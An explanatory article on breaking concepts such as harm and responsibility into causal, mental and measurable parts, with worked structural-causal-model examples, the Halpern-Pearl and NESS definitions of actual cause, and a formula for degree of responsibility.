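# Breaking vague concepts such as responsibility and harm into causal and measurable parts for machine reasoning

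## What does it mean to break a concept into parts a machine can use?

Decomposing a vague concept means replacing it with named parts and a rule for combining those parts into a verdict or a score. This matters most for concepts such as responsibility, blame and harm, which people use every day without exact definitions. People share enough background that a nurse, a judge and a patient's daughter can usually agree that a botched injection harmed somebody without needing a theory of harm. Software that makes decisions has no such informal understanding. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give this as their reason for wanting a formal definition. They also note that the proposal for Europe's AI Act contained over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" while stakeholders were still asking for the word to be defined.

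Suppose a hospital's system picks drug doses, and another program has to evaluate the sentence "The hospital's system harmed the patient." That program would first need an event for what the system did (it ordered a high dose) and one for what happened to the patient (she did not recover). Each event has to be one value of a variable that could have had a different value, so that the program can reason about alternatives. The program would also need a causal link between the events, since patients can get worse for other reasons. It would need a comparison, because "worse off" is incomplete without "than on the standard dose" or "than with no drug at all". Finally, it would need a standard of wellbeing to rank a cured infection with damaged kidneys against an uncured infection with healthy kidneys.

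People can agree on most of these parts and still disagree about the conclusion. Beckers and his co-authors describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses one operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may both accept that the patient would probably have lived had a human made the diagnosis. The hospital can still reply that using the system was the best available policy, so the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy. The two sides disagree only about which comparison to make. Beckers and his co-authors admit that a causal model will not settle this, but argue that the two sides cannot debate it properly until somebody has made the causal structure explicit.

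### Causal, mental and observable parts

The parts in that list are mostly causal: they concern what brought about what, and what would have happened otherwise. Change the sentence to "the hospital is responsible for what happened" and causal parts no longer suffice. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, put it in one line: responsibility presupposes causality "but is not reducible to it". From attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain and judge conduct, they take five further parts:

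- *Intention*: the agent performed the action deliberately. This concerns the action itself and leaves its outcome aside.
- *Voluntariness*: the agent acted freely, without coercion, orders or pressure from the situation.
- *Foreknowledge*: the agent knew what would result, or should have foreseen it.
- *Controllability*: the agent had the means, skill or opportunity to prevent the outcome.
- *Obligation*: the agent had a duty to prevent it.

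These are the mental and normative parts, and one of the researchers' test cases shows why they matter. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. Workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader and the soldier under him know this, but the general does not. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, and the workers are injured. All three men are part of the causal chain, but they differ mostly in knowledge and freedom. The general did not know about the workers, the soldier knew but had little freedom, and the platoon leader had both knowledge and freedom.

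The border between causal and mental parts is blurred. Controllability is largely causal, since it depends on whether the agent could have changed the outcome, and "should have foreseen" brings a norm into what looks like a fact about somebody's mind. Mental parts can also rest directly on causal ones. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) represents an agent's beliefs as a probability distribution over causal models, so believing a drug is safe means putting most of one's probability on models in which it does no damage. The paper represents the agent's preferences as a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could turn out.

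Observable parts are those that somebody can score. A hospital chart records blood values, days on the ward and perhaps a pain rating, rather than "harm" itself. Social scientists call these recorded variables indicators. In the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) illustrate indicators with the concept of text that demeans a social group. One indicator counts the passages that equate the group with an animal, another counts those that equate it with a disease, and so on; the sum is the measurement. Getting from a contested idea to such a list requires a separate step, which they call systematization. An observable part often stands in for a causal one. For example, "kidney damage" may be a variable in a causal model, and the hospital decides that it equals 1 when a blood value is above some threshold.

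### A causal model of one prescription

The standard way to write down the causal parts is a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from the values of others. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives such a model four components. Background (exogenous) variables get their values from outside the model, and modelled (endogenous) variables get theirs from inside it. The other two components are a function for each modelled variable and a probability distribution over the background variables, which summarizes how the world outside the model varies from case to case.

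An invented hospital will serve as an example. Its program treats a lung infection, and the model has three modelled variables: *D* is 1 for a high dose and 0 for a standard one, *S* is 1 if the patient suffers kidney damage, and *R* is 1 if she recovers. The background variables are *F* (1 if she is frail), *I* (1 if the infection is stubborn) and *K* (1 if the program misreads her chart). The equations are:

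- *D* = 1 if *F* = *K*, and 0 otherwise. The program aims to give robust patients the high dose and frail patients the standard one, and a misread chart reverses the choice.
- *S* = *D* × *F*. The high dose damages the kidneys of frail patients and nobody else's.
- *R* = (1 − *S*) × max(*D*, 1 − *I*). A patient recovers if her kidneys hold out and either the dose is high or the infection is mild.

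The graph of the model has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation. Arrows therefore run from dose to side effect, from dose to recovery, from side effect to recovery, and from the background variables to whatever they influence. The graph is useful but contains less information than the equations, since an arrow does not show whether the dose helps or hurts.

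A context is one assignment of values to all the background variables. Because the equations contain no loops, a context fixes everything else. Let the patient be frail, the infection mild and the chart misread (*F* = 1, *I* = 0, *K* = 1). Then *D* = 1, so *S* = 1, so *R* = 0: she gets the high dose, her kidneys suffer, and she does not recover. Much of the formal work on causation and harm treats the context as known and asks for a verdict in that one case. When nobody knows the context, the probabilities come in. Say the program misreads one chart in five, whatever the infection, and that a thousand patients divide up like this:

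| Patients | Number | Put on the high dose by the program | Recover on the high dose? | Recover on the standard dose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, mild infection | 400 | 320 | yes | yes |
| Robust, stubborn infection | 100 | 80 | yes | no |
| Frail, mild infection | 300 | 60 | no | yes |
| Frail, stubborn infection | 200 | 40 | no | no |

Someone who only *observes* this hospital reads its records. Of the 500 patients on the high dose, 400 (80%) recovered, compared with 320 (64%) of the 500 on the standard dose. In symbols, P(*R* = 1 | *D* = 1) = 0.80 and P(*R* = 1 | *D* = 0) = 0.64. The high dose looks like the better treatment.

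An *intervention* sets a variable to a value, overriding its equation and leaving the other equations alone. Setting *D* = 1 gives every patient the high dose, whatever her chart looks like. Only the 500 robust patients then recover, which is written P(*R* = 1 | do(*D* = 1)) = 0.50. Setting *D* = 0 instead lets the 700 with mild infections recover, so P(*R* = 1 | do(*D* = 0)) = 0.70. This reverses the ranking in the records, where the high dose looked better because the program mostly gave it to robust patients, for whom it was safe. Bareinboim and his co-authors construct a starker reversal, in which 74% of people who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't, but giving it to everyone would lower survival to 25%, against 40% if nobody took it.

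A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in this same case had some variable been different. Interventional questions typically look forward, while counterfactual ones look back at events that have already occurred, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) puts the contrast. Suppose a Mrs Adler got the high dose, suffered kidney damage and did not recover. Would she have recovered on the standard dose? The procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry has three steps:

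1. Update the probabilities of the background variables on what actually happened. Only frail patients suffer kidney damage, so Mrs Adler is frail, and the program must have misread her chart. Her infection is still unknown, but of the 100 frail patients on the high dose, 60 had a mild one.
2. Replace the equation for the dose with *D* = 0.
3. Recompute. Her kidneys now hold out, and she recovers if the infection was mild.

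The answer is 60%. It differs from the 64% in the records and from the 70% that would result if everyone had the standard dose, because it uses evidence from her own case. The updating has to come before the change of equation because that evidence comes from the actual world, in which she had the high dose.

The three figures are close together here, but they don't have to be. Of the 180 patients who did not recover on the standard dose, only 20 were robust, so only 11% would have recovered on the high dose. Giving everyone the high dose cures 50%. A lawyer who used that 50% to argue that the hospital should have given one of those 180 patients more of the drug would overstate the patient's chance of recovery on the high dose more than fourfold.

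### Why data alone leave the counterfactual open

All these numbers came from the equations, which a real hospital does not have. It has records, which contain correlations, and perhaps a randomized trial. The records alone could not rank the two doses correctly. A trial would rank them correctly, because assigning doses by coin flip is a physical version of striking out the equation for *D*, but it would still not answer the question about Mrs Adler.

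Even perfect hospital records and a perfect trial cannot settle whether the standard dose would have cured Mrs Adler, because each patient gets one dose and nobody sees both outcomes in the same person. The trial shows that 700 of every 1,000 patients would recover on the standard dose. The records show that 320 of those are in the group that the program puts on the standard dose anyway, so the other 380 must be among the 500 whom it puts on the high dose. Of those 500, 400 recovered on the high dose and 100, including Mrs Adler, did not. The 380 may all belong to the 400 who recovered, in which case the standard dose would not have helped any of the 100. Or they may include all of the 100, in which case it would certainly have cured her. We can write a structural causal model for either possibility, and both models reproduce every figure in the records and the trial, but her chance of recovery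 on the standard dose is 0 in one and 1 in the other.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which are seeing (observation), doing (intervention) and imagining (counterfactuals). Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, some other model gives all the same answers at a lower level but different answers at a higher one. The exceptions have probability zero if a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution. More data from the lower level therefore do not help answer the higher-level questions, but an assumption about the mechanism does.

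In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ted was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like him, 11% of those exposed get the disease, compared with 6% of those not exposed. To win damages under American civil law, he must show that he would more likely than not have stayed healthy without the exposure. Even if exposure was unrelated to people's underlying susceptibility, the data show only that this probability is between 0.45 and 1. Researchers call such a quantity partially identified because the data limit its range but don't determine its exact value. Adding the plausible-sounding assumption that asbestos never protects anybody from cancer makes the probability exactly 5/11, about 0.45, so Ted loses.

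### What a decomposition must deliver

A usable decomposition has to supply defined parts, a rule for combining them, and some way to check the results against cases.

The definitions must be precise enough that two people reading the same file would assign the same values. Yu and his co-authors therefore specify that intention concerns the action, not the outcome. Under this definition, a driver who swerves on purpose and hits a cyclist he never saw has acted intentionally. Without that clause, annotators would disagree about the case. The range of values must be chosen just as carefully. In the hospital example, *D* has two values, so the only alternative to the high dose is the standard one. Adding a third value for "no drug" would create a new comparison, which might change the verdict.

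The rule for combining the parts is easy to overlook, because a list of parts already looks like an analysis. Under one simple rule, the system harmed Mrs Adler if it ordered the high dose, she did not recover, and she would have recovered on the standard dose. The model above then gives a probability of 0.6 that the system harmed her. This rule is too simple, because it fails when a backup would have brought about the same outcome, and a proper definition of actual cause has to handle that case. Rules for scores leave even more room for choice. If an agent completely foresaw an accident but had no control over it, foreknowledge is 1 and controllability is 0. Averaging the two gives a responsibility of 0.5, while multiplying them gives 0, and the parts themselves give no reason to prefer either. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) contains a more ambitious rule, for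 harms that involve a whole chain of companies. Each party gets a weight between 0 and 1 in proportion to its causal contribution, to the extent that it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and any remaining responsibility goes to institutions. Assigning the remainder to institutions is a moral decision, because it rules out in advance the possibility that some of the harm is nobody's responsibility.

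A decomposition can't be checked against a direct measurement of harm or blame, because none exists. Wallach and colleagues stress that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted labels, so they recommend gathering several kinds of evidence, starting with whether the list of parts looks reasonable to an outsider. A colleague might notice, for instance, that the indicators for demeaning text leave out common slurs. Another approach is to collect human judgments. Yu and colleagues had two psychology experts judge each scenario separately, without seeing the values of the five parts. The experts gave exactly the same answer 86.8% of the time, which is high for questions about blame. The researchers then kept only the 7,639 questions on which the two agreed. This makes the test cleaner but removes the disputed cases, where a decomposition would help most.

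Philosophers test a definition by looking for a single case in which it gives an answer that hardly anyone can accept. If they find one, they have to decide whether to give up the definition or the intuition. Bradley, whom Beckers and his co-authors quote, reviewed how accounts of harm had fared against such cases and instead proposed replacing the concept with "more well-behaved notions."

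## When does one event count as the cause of another?

The simplest test is the *but-for test*, which counts one event as the cause of another if the second would not have happened but for the first. The simple rule for Mrs Adler, that the system harmed her if she would have recovered on the standard dose, was a but-for test. Lawyers use the test routinely, and it is easy to program: set the suspected cause to some other value, recompute the equations and check whether the outcome still occurs.

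The but-for test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the test. Billy's throw also fails, because the bottle would have broken without it. Under the test, neither throw counts as a cause, even though Suzy's rock broke the bottle.

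Philosophers call it *preemption* when one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have brought about. In such cases, a but-for test would give wrongdoers an easy defence. A hospital that gave a fatal overdose at noon could escape responsibility by showing that the night nurse had misread the same chart and would have given the same overdose at midnight. Chockler and Halpern also point out in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) that if a candidate wins by eleven votes to none, no single vote passes the test, because changing any one of them would not change the winner.

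### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl responded with a definition of *actual cause*, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. The definition always applies to one structural causal model in one context. The candidate cause, *X* = *x*, is one or more variables with particular values, and the outcome φ is any statement about the values of variables. Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

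- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and φ both actually happened. This excludes events that never took place.
- **AC2.** There is another value *x*′ for *X*, and a set *W* of other variables (possibly empty), such that φ would not have happened if *X* had been *x*′ while the variables in *W* kept the values they actually had. In symbols, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ, where *M* is the model, *u* the context, *w* the actual values of *W*, and the square brackets hold the interventions.
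- **AC3.** *X* is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. Without this clause, if Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, then so did the combination of her throwing and sneezing.

AC2, the main condition, is the but-for test when *W* is empty, so any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause. When *W* isn't empty, AC2 lets us hold some facts of the case fixed, which can keep a backup cause from producing the same outcome. If a cause consists of several events, Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*.

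### Suzy and Billy in two models

A naive model has three variables: *ST* (Suzy throws), *BT* (Billy throws) and *BS* (the bottle shatters). The equation is *BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*), and both children actually throw. If *ST* is set to 0, Billy still throws, so *BS* stays at 1. The only other variable that can be held fixed is *BT*, and holding it at its actual value of 1 changes nothing. Suzy's throw is therefore not a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning neither is Billy's. Setting both to 0 changes *BS* to 0, so the two throws together are a cause and each is part of it.

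That would be a sensible answer if the two rocks had struck at the same instant. The naive model can't distinguish that story from the real one, because it has no variable for whose rock hit. Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to add two: *SH* (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and *BH* (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle). The equations become:

- *SH* = *ST*
- *BH* = *BT* × (1 − *SH*), so Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit
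- *BS* = max(*SH*, *BH*)

| What we set | *SH* | *BH* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (both throw) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *ST* = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *ST* = 0, holding *BH* at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *BT* = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *BT* = 0, holding *BH* at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw still fails the plain but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so AC2 permits holding *BH* at 0, and then the bottle does not break without Suzy's throw, which makes her throw a cause. The same argument for Billy's throw would require holding *SH* at 0, which AC2 forbids because Suzy's rock did hit. Whatever else we hold fixed, her rock breaks the bottle even without Billy's throw. His throw no longer counts even as part of a cause, because Suzy's throw meets the other two conditions alone and so the pair of throws fails AC3.

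The scenario used to show that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter is strange. Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy throws at the standing bottle and misses, even though he never misses. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that one might want to disallow the scenario for that reason. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) concede that holding variables at their actual values looks ad hoc at first, but defend it with a different kind of case. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a bank's loan decision both through her salary and through how reliable the bank thinks she is. Holding perceived reliability fixed isolates the effect through salary, which some people may consider legitimate. This case shows that holding variables fixed is useful for separating causal routes, but it doesn't make the scenario in which Billy misses any less strange.

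The bigger worry is that the verdict changed when the variables did. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest. In a model with one variable for each and one for the fire, lightning and the match are each only part of a cause. If the model adds a variable for "the match fell and there was no lightning", and the fire depends on that variable or on lightning, then lightning becomes the sole cause, even though the physical facts are the same. Halpern considers this a feature, because including a variable shows that somebody cares about the distinction. This reply is convincing for Suzy and Billy, since a film of the scene would show whose rock hit. It is much weaker for the forest fire, where the arsonist's lawyer could choose the model in which the match is not a cause.

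### What changed between 2005 and 2015

The 2005 version also tests for dependence under special circumstances, but it allows circumstances that never occurred. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, one may suppose that Billy did not throw. But one could then suppose that Suzy did not throw, and wrongly count Billy's throw as a cause. The second half of AC2 prevents this by requiring that, with the candidate cause in place, the outcome persist when any of the supposed changes are made and any of the remaining variables are returned to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and *BH* is returned to its actual value of 0. The 2015 version doesn't need this check because the circumstances it allows only hold variables at their actual values.

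Everything that is a cause or part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the 2005 version, but not the other way round. In the forest example, the 2005 version makes the lightning and the match each a full cause. Some of the other causes it adds are hard to accept. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Nobody who voted for B caused A's victory. But if a third candidate is on the ballot and receives no votes, the 2005 version counts B's two voters as causes of A's victory. It lets us suppose that eight of A's voters had switched to the third candidate, in which case one B voter doing the same would produce a tie. The 2015 version doesn't allow that supposition, so it doesn't count B's voters as causes.

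The newer version also fails in some cases. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there, to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed, the employer survives only because of the antidote, so every version counts the antidote as a cause of his survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. To avoid this verdict, Halpern resorts to ranking scenarios by how normal they are.

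### A rival from the law

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, short for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. This holds even if another set would otherwise have produced the outcome. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translated the test into structural equations. A set of values is sufficient if, through the outcome's own equation, it fixes the outcome whatever values the other modelled variables take. An indirect cause is connected to the outcome by a chain in which each step meets the test.

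The two approaches differ on duplicated causes. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes two factories that start production at the same moment, each discharging enough waste to make a village's water undrinkable. NESS counts each factory as a cause, since either discharge was sufficient by itself, while the 2015 definition counts only the pair as a cause.

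Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often his "parts of causes". Calling those parts causes would settle the case of the factories, but it would not settle every case. One exception is a set of equations from Beckers that can be read as the wiring of a lamp. The lamp is lit if the mains are working and the wall switch is on, or if an emergency generator is running. The generator runs exactly when the mains fail. Suppose the mains fail while the switch happens to be on, and the lamp is lit. Under NESS the switch is not a cause, as an electrician would also say, because the generator was enough and the switch added nothing. Under the 2005 definition the switch is a cause, because we may suppose that the mains were working. Under the 2015 definition the switch and the power cut are together a cause, of which the switch is a part, because the lamp would have been dark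 if the mains had worked and the switch had been off.

Under NESS, if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, her *not* throwing is a cause of the bottle breaking, which Beckers calls unacceptable. This follows from the chain rule, because her not throwing meant that her rock didn't hit, which was necessary for Billy's rock to hit an intact bottle and break it. His *counterfactual NESS* definition adds a condition. The event must be a NESS cause along some path of variables, and some alternative to it must fail to be a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path or any part of it. When Suzy throws, the path runs only through *SH* (whether her rock hits). Not throwing would have led to the same outcome only through both *SH* and *BH* (whether Billy's rock hits), so her throw made a difference to how the bottle broke and counts as a cause. When she doesn't throw, the path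 runs through *SH* and *BH*. Her not throwing isn't a cause, because throwing would also have broken the bottle through *SH*, which is part of that path.

Researchers disagree even about how to formalize NESS. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, offered an earlier version and gave conditions under which it matches the Halpern-Pearl definition. Beckers objects with a story about a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if he loses his nerve. The trainee loses his nerve, the supervisor shoots, and the victim dies, yet Halpern's version does not count her shot as a cause. There is no agreed procedure for choosing between definitions. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and *Counterfactual Spaces*, a 2026 paper, notes that some authors now favour a pluralist approach over searching for a single definition.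 A program that reports causes should therefore name the definition it used.

### How a machine computes the verdict

In a small model, the machine can check every combination of variables to hold fixed. To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, it sets *ST* to 0 and tries all eight combinations of holding *BT*, *SH* and *BH* at their actual values or leaving them free. The bottle stays intact in two of the eight (holding *BH*, with or without *BT*), so her throw is a cause. When the machine tests Billy's throw the same way, the bottle shatters in all eight combinations of *ST*, *SH* and *BH*, so his throw is not a cause.

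Finding every cause, including causes made up of several events, takes longer. Each variable upstream of the outcome can be part of the candidate cause, held fixed, or left alone, so fifteen variables give about 14 million combinations and thirty give about 206 trillion.

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large case. His proof starts with any formula built from true-or-false variables and asks whether some assignment of values makes it true. It then builds a causal model in which a master variable switches all those variables on or off together, and the outcome is 1 exactly when the master is on and the formula is true. In the actual context, everything is 0. To test whether the master's being off caused the outcome to be 0, we switch it on, which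 switches on all the formula's variables except those we hold at 0. Choosing which variables to hold is the same as choosing an assignment, so the master's being off is a cause exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A method that always answered the causal question quickly could therefore be used to solve every such logic puzzle quickly.

Checking whether a candidate is a cause is *DP-complete* when the candidate can be any size. A problem in the class DP combines two tasks, showing that one kind of example exists and showing that another kind does not. Here, AC2 requires that there be a suitable set of variables to hold fixed, and AC3 requires that every smaller candidate fail. The 2005 definition is even harder to check, because for each proposed circumstance the machine must also check all the subsets in the definition's extra clause.

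Unless P equals NP, the result rules out a general method that is guaranteed to be fast on large models, but small models remain manageable. It also makes it much easier to defend a claim that dependence exists than a claim that an event was not a cause. Someone who claims dependence can list the variables to hold fixed, and a sceptic can confirm the claim by solving the equations once. Nobody knows a similarly short way to prove, for every model, that an event was *not* a cause.

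*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents TrAC, the first algorithm guaranteed to list all the actual causes under the 2015 definition and nothing else. Earlier programs either found one smallest cause, in models with only true-or-false variables, or sampled alternatives without any guarantee. TrAC assumes the outcome did not happen and works backwards through the equations to find which combinations of values are compatible with that. It generates sets of variables by repeatedly replacing a variable with its direct causes, tries every way of dividing each set into a candidate cause and variables to hold fixed, and discards candidates that contain a smaller cause. In the bottle example, it returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit. In the worst case, the computation still grows as three to the power of the number of upstream variables,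 and the researchers tested it on random models of up to 15 variables. They note that scores such as the degree of responsibility require the full set of causes.

Other programmers write the definition as logical rules. In *answer set programming*, the programmer states facts and rules, and a solver finds the collections of facts that satisfy them all. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, encode causation as a chain. An event causes a fact if the event occurs, the fact is one of its effects, and the fact holds at the next moment. The fact then causes any automatic event for which it is a precondition. If the next event is someone's free choice, the program derives "enables" instead of "causes". If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. The program can then simulate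 alternative versions of the story to check, for example, whether the outcome would have happened anyway.

Sarmiento and colleagues translated a NESS-based definition into the same kind of program and proved that the translation derives exactly the causal relations the definition implies. Their rules use the order of events to handle preemption. If the speaker factory pollutes the lake a few hours before the medicine factory starts, the speaker factory is the cause. They built this because many earlier programs for machine ethics had no account of causation. Some compared the world before and after an action and attributed every difference to the action. If a hitman shoots somebody on the tracks just before an agent diverts a trolley, such a program attributes the death to the agent.

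### Causation without structural equations

Structural equations suit a fixed list of variables better than a changing world, so several researchers have tried to define actual cause without them. Halpern and Pass simplify the 2015 definition. In their version, *A* is a cause of *B* if both are true and, for some other true statement *C*, *B* would have been false had *A* been false and *C* still true. A minimality condition replaces AC3. This definition works in any system that can evaluate counterfactuals, including the older approach of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which "had *A* been false" refers to the possible worlds most similar to ours where *A* is false. Halpern and Pass prove that their definition agrees with the 2015 one under a suitable restriction on *C*. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) contains a related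 theorem that restates Halpern's definition using counterfactual conditionals instead of interventions.

With a different restriction on *C*, the two definitions give different results. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. He runs away, and it explodes. Under the 2015 definition, his running away was a cause because there was a code he could have entered. Under the new one, the answer depends on what he would have typed had he stayed, so running away was a cause only if he knew the code. That seems right for 100 digits, but Halpern and Pass think the 2015 definition gives the better result for a one-digit code. The new definition also requires someone to decide which worlds are most similar. If Suzy doesn't throw either in the most similar world where Billy doesn't throw, Billy's throw becomes a cause of the broken bottle.

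Other researchers use the *situation calculus*, a logical language in which a history is a sequence of named actions, each with preconditions and effects. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) argues that a definition very close to the plain but-for test is enough in a language this rich. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, cover actions whose results the agent doesn't control, such as a robot's move into a risky area that may or may not leave it vulnerable. An action *certainly causes* an outcome if it is a cause however the environment responds, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause under at least one response. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) keeps causal models but allows them to be nondeterministic. It counts an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it in some simplified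 version of the true model, and Billy's throw is again not a cause.

Continuous change raises a further difficulty, because an effect can arrive long after the action that produced it. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, work through a toy nuclear reactor whose core starts at −50 degrees:

| Second | Event | Core temperature | Rise per second afterwards |
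|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 | The cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | Somebody measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 | Somebody fixes the pipe | 1,400 | – |

The core passes 1,000 degrees at second 22. The last action before that is the radiation measurement, which has no effect on the temperature. Under the definition, the *primary cause* is the action that completed the conditions driving the temperature when it passed the threshold. Those conditions are a ruptured pipe and failed cooling, so the cooling failure, which completed them, is the primary cause.

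To check such a verdict, the researchers delete the primary cause and see whether another action becomes the primary cause. If one does, it was a backup, and they delete it too, repeating until no primary cause remains. In such systems, a backup can occur before the cause. For example, if nobody had fixed the pipe, the rupture alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees by second 35. In the actual case, the pipe was fixed, and without the cooling failure the core would have reached only 685 degrees by second 26, so the cooling failure passes the check.

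Yet the rupture mattered just as much. With intact pipes and failed cooling, the core would have been at 555 degrees at second 26. Under the definition, only the later fault is a primary cause, and Khan and his co-authors leave indirect causes for future work. They also acknowledge that passing the deletion test doesn't prove a definition correct, since a definition under which the last real action in the log is always the cause would pass it too.

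## How can responsibility for an outcome be given a number?

An event either is an actual cause or it isn't, but people often treat responsibility as a matter of degree. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters seems to have contributed more to the victory than a voter in an 11–0 win. The word "responsibility" has several meanings, so anyone who wants to put a number on that difference must first choose which one to measure.

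In 2012, Robert McDonald ran for the city council of Walton, Kentucky, and tied with his opponent at 669 votes each. His wife Katie, who worked nights at a hospital, had woken up ten minutes before the polls closed and asked him whether she should run over and vote. He told her not to bother. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, use her case to explain six kinds of responsibility that the philosopher Nicole Vincent distinguishes:

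- *Capacity*: Katie was able to vote and entitled to.
- *Causal*: her husband would have won had she voted.
- *Role*: she had duties as a voter and as his wife, and other people had expectations about how much her vote would matter.
- *Outcome*: she is responsible, to some extent, for the tie. This follows from her causal and role responsibility together.
- *Virtue*: she is a conscientious person in general.
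- *Liability*: she deserves a certain amount of blame, which depends on outcome responsibility and character.

A woman's missed vote changed the outcome, but nobody had expected one vote to matter, and her husband did not blame her. Lagnado and Gerstenberg suggest that if she had skipped the vote to see a lover, her outcome responsibility would be the same, but we would blame her more.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses of responsibility, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. They focus on who can bear each kind. A company can bear all four. In their framework, an AI system can cause an accident and can have tasks, but it has no legal duties or liability because no legal system treats it as a legal person, and no moral duties or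 moral responsibility because it cannot choose to act otherwise. "The ship's autopilot was responsible for the collision" can therefore be true in the causal sense and false in the moral one. They treat causal responsibility as necessary for both legal liability and moral responsibility, so it is a sensible place to start measuring.

### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern measure only causal responsibility, and they deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives the agent had. They build on the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows us to test for dependence in circumstances that never occurred. Their *degree of responsibility* reflects how far we have to depart from the facts to find such a circumstance:

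degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

In the 11–0 election, changing one vote would not have changed the result. If five voters had switched sides, the count would have been 6–5, and any one of the other six could then have changed the result by switching too. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, *k* is 0 for each of the six winning voters, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, while the five who voted for the loser have 0. In a 1,001–0 election, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/501.

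These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide, so they are not shares of a fixed total, and nobody could use them directly to divide a bill for damages. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, point out that this agrees with legal practice in other areas, where courts do not shorten a murderer's sentence merely because he had accomplices.

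They also apply the formula to a siege in London, where three police marksmen shot a drunk barrister who was aiming a gun at them. Each of the three wounds would have killed him. Two of the shots would have to be removed before his death depended on the third, so each marksman gets a responsibility of 1/3. The barrister gets 1, because in their model nobody would have fired if he had not taken aim. An inquest ruled that the police had fired lawfully, but the formula does not take lawfulness into account, so three gangsters firing the same shots would also get 1/3 each.

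The formula is also useful outside ethics as a measure of redundancy. A component whose degree of responsibility for a system's success is 1 is a single point of failure. If three components can each do the job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system survives the failure of any two.

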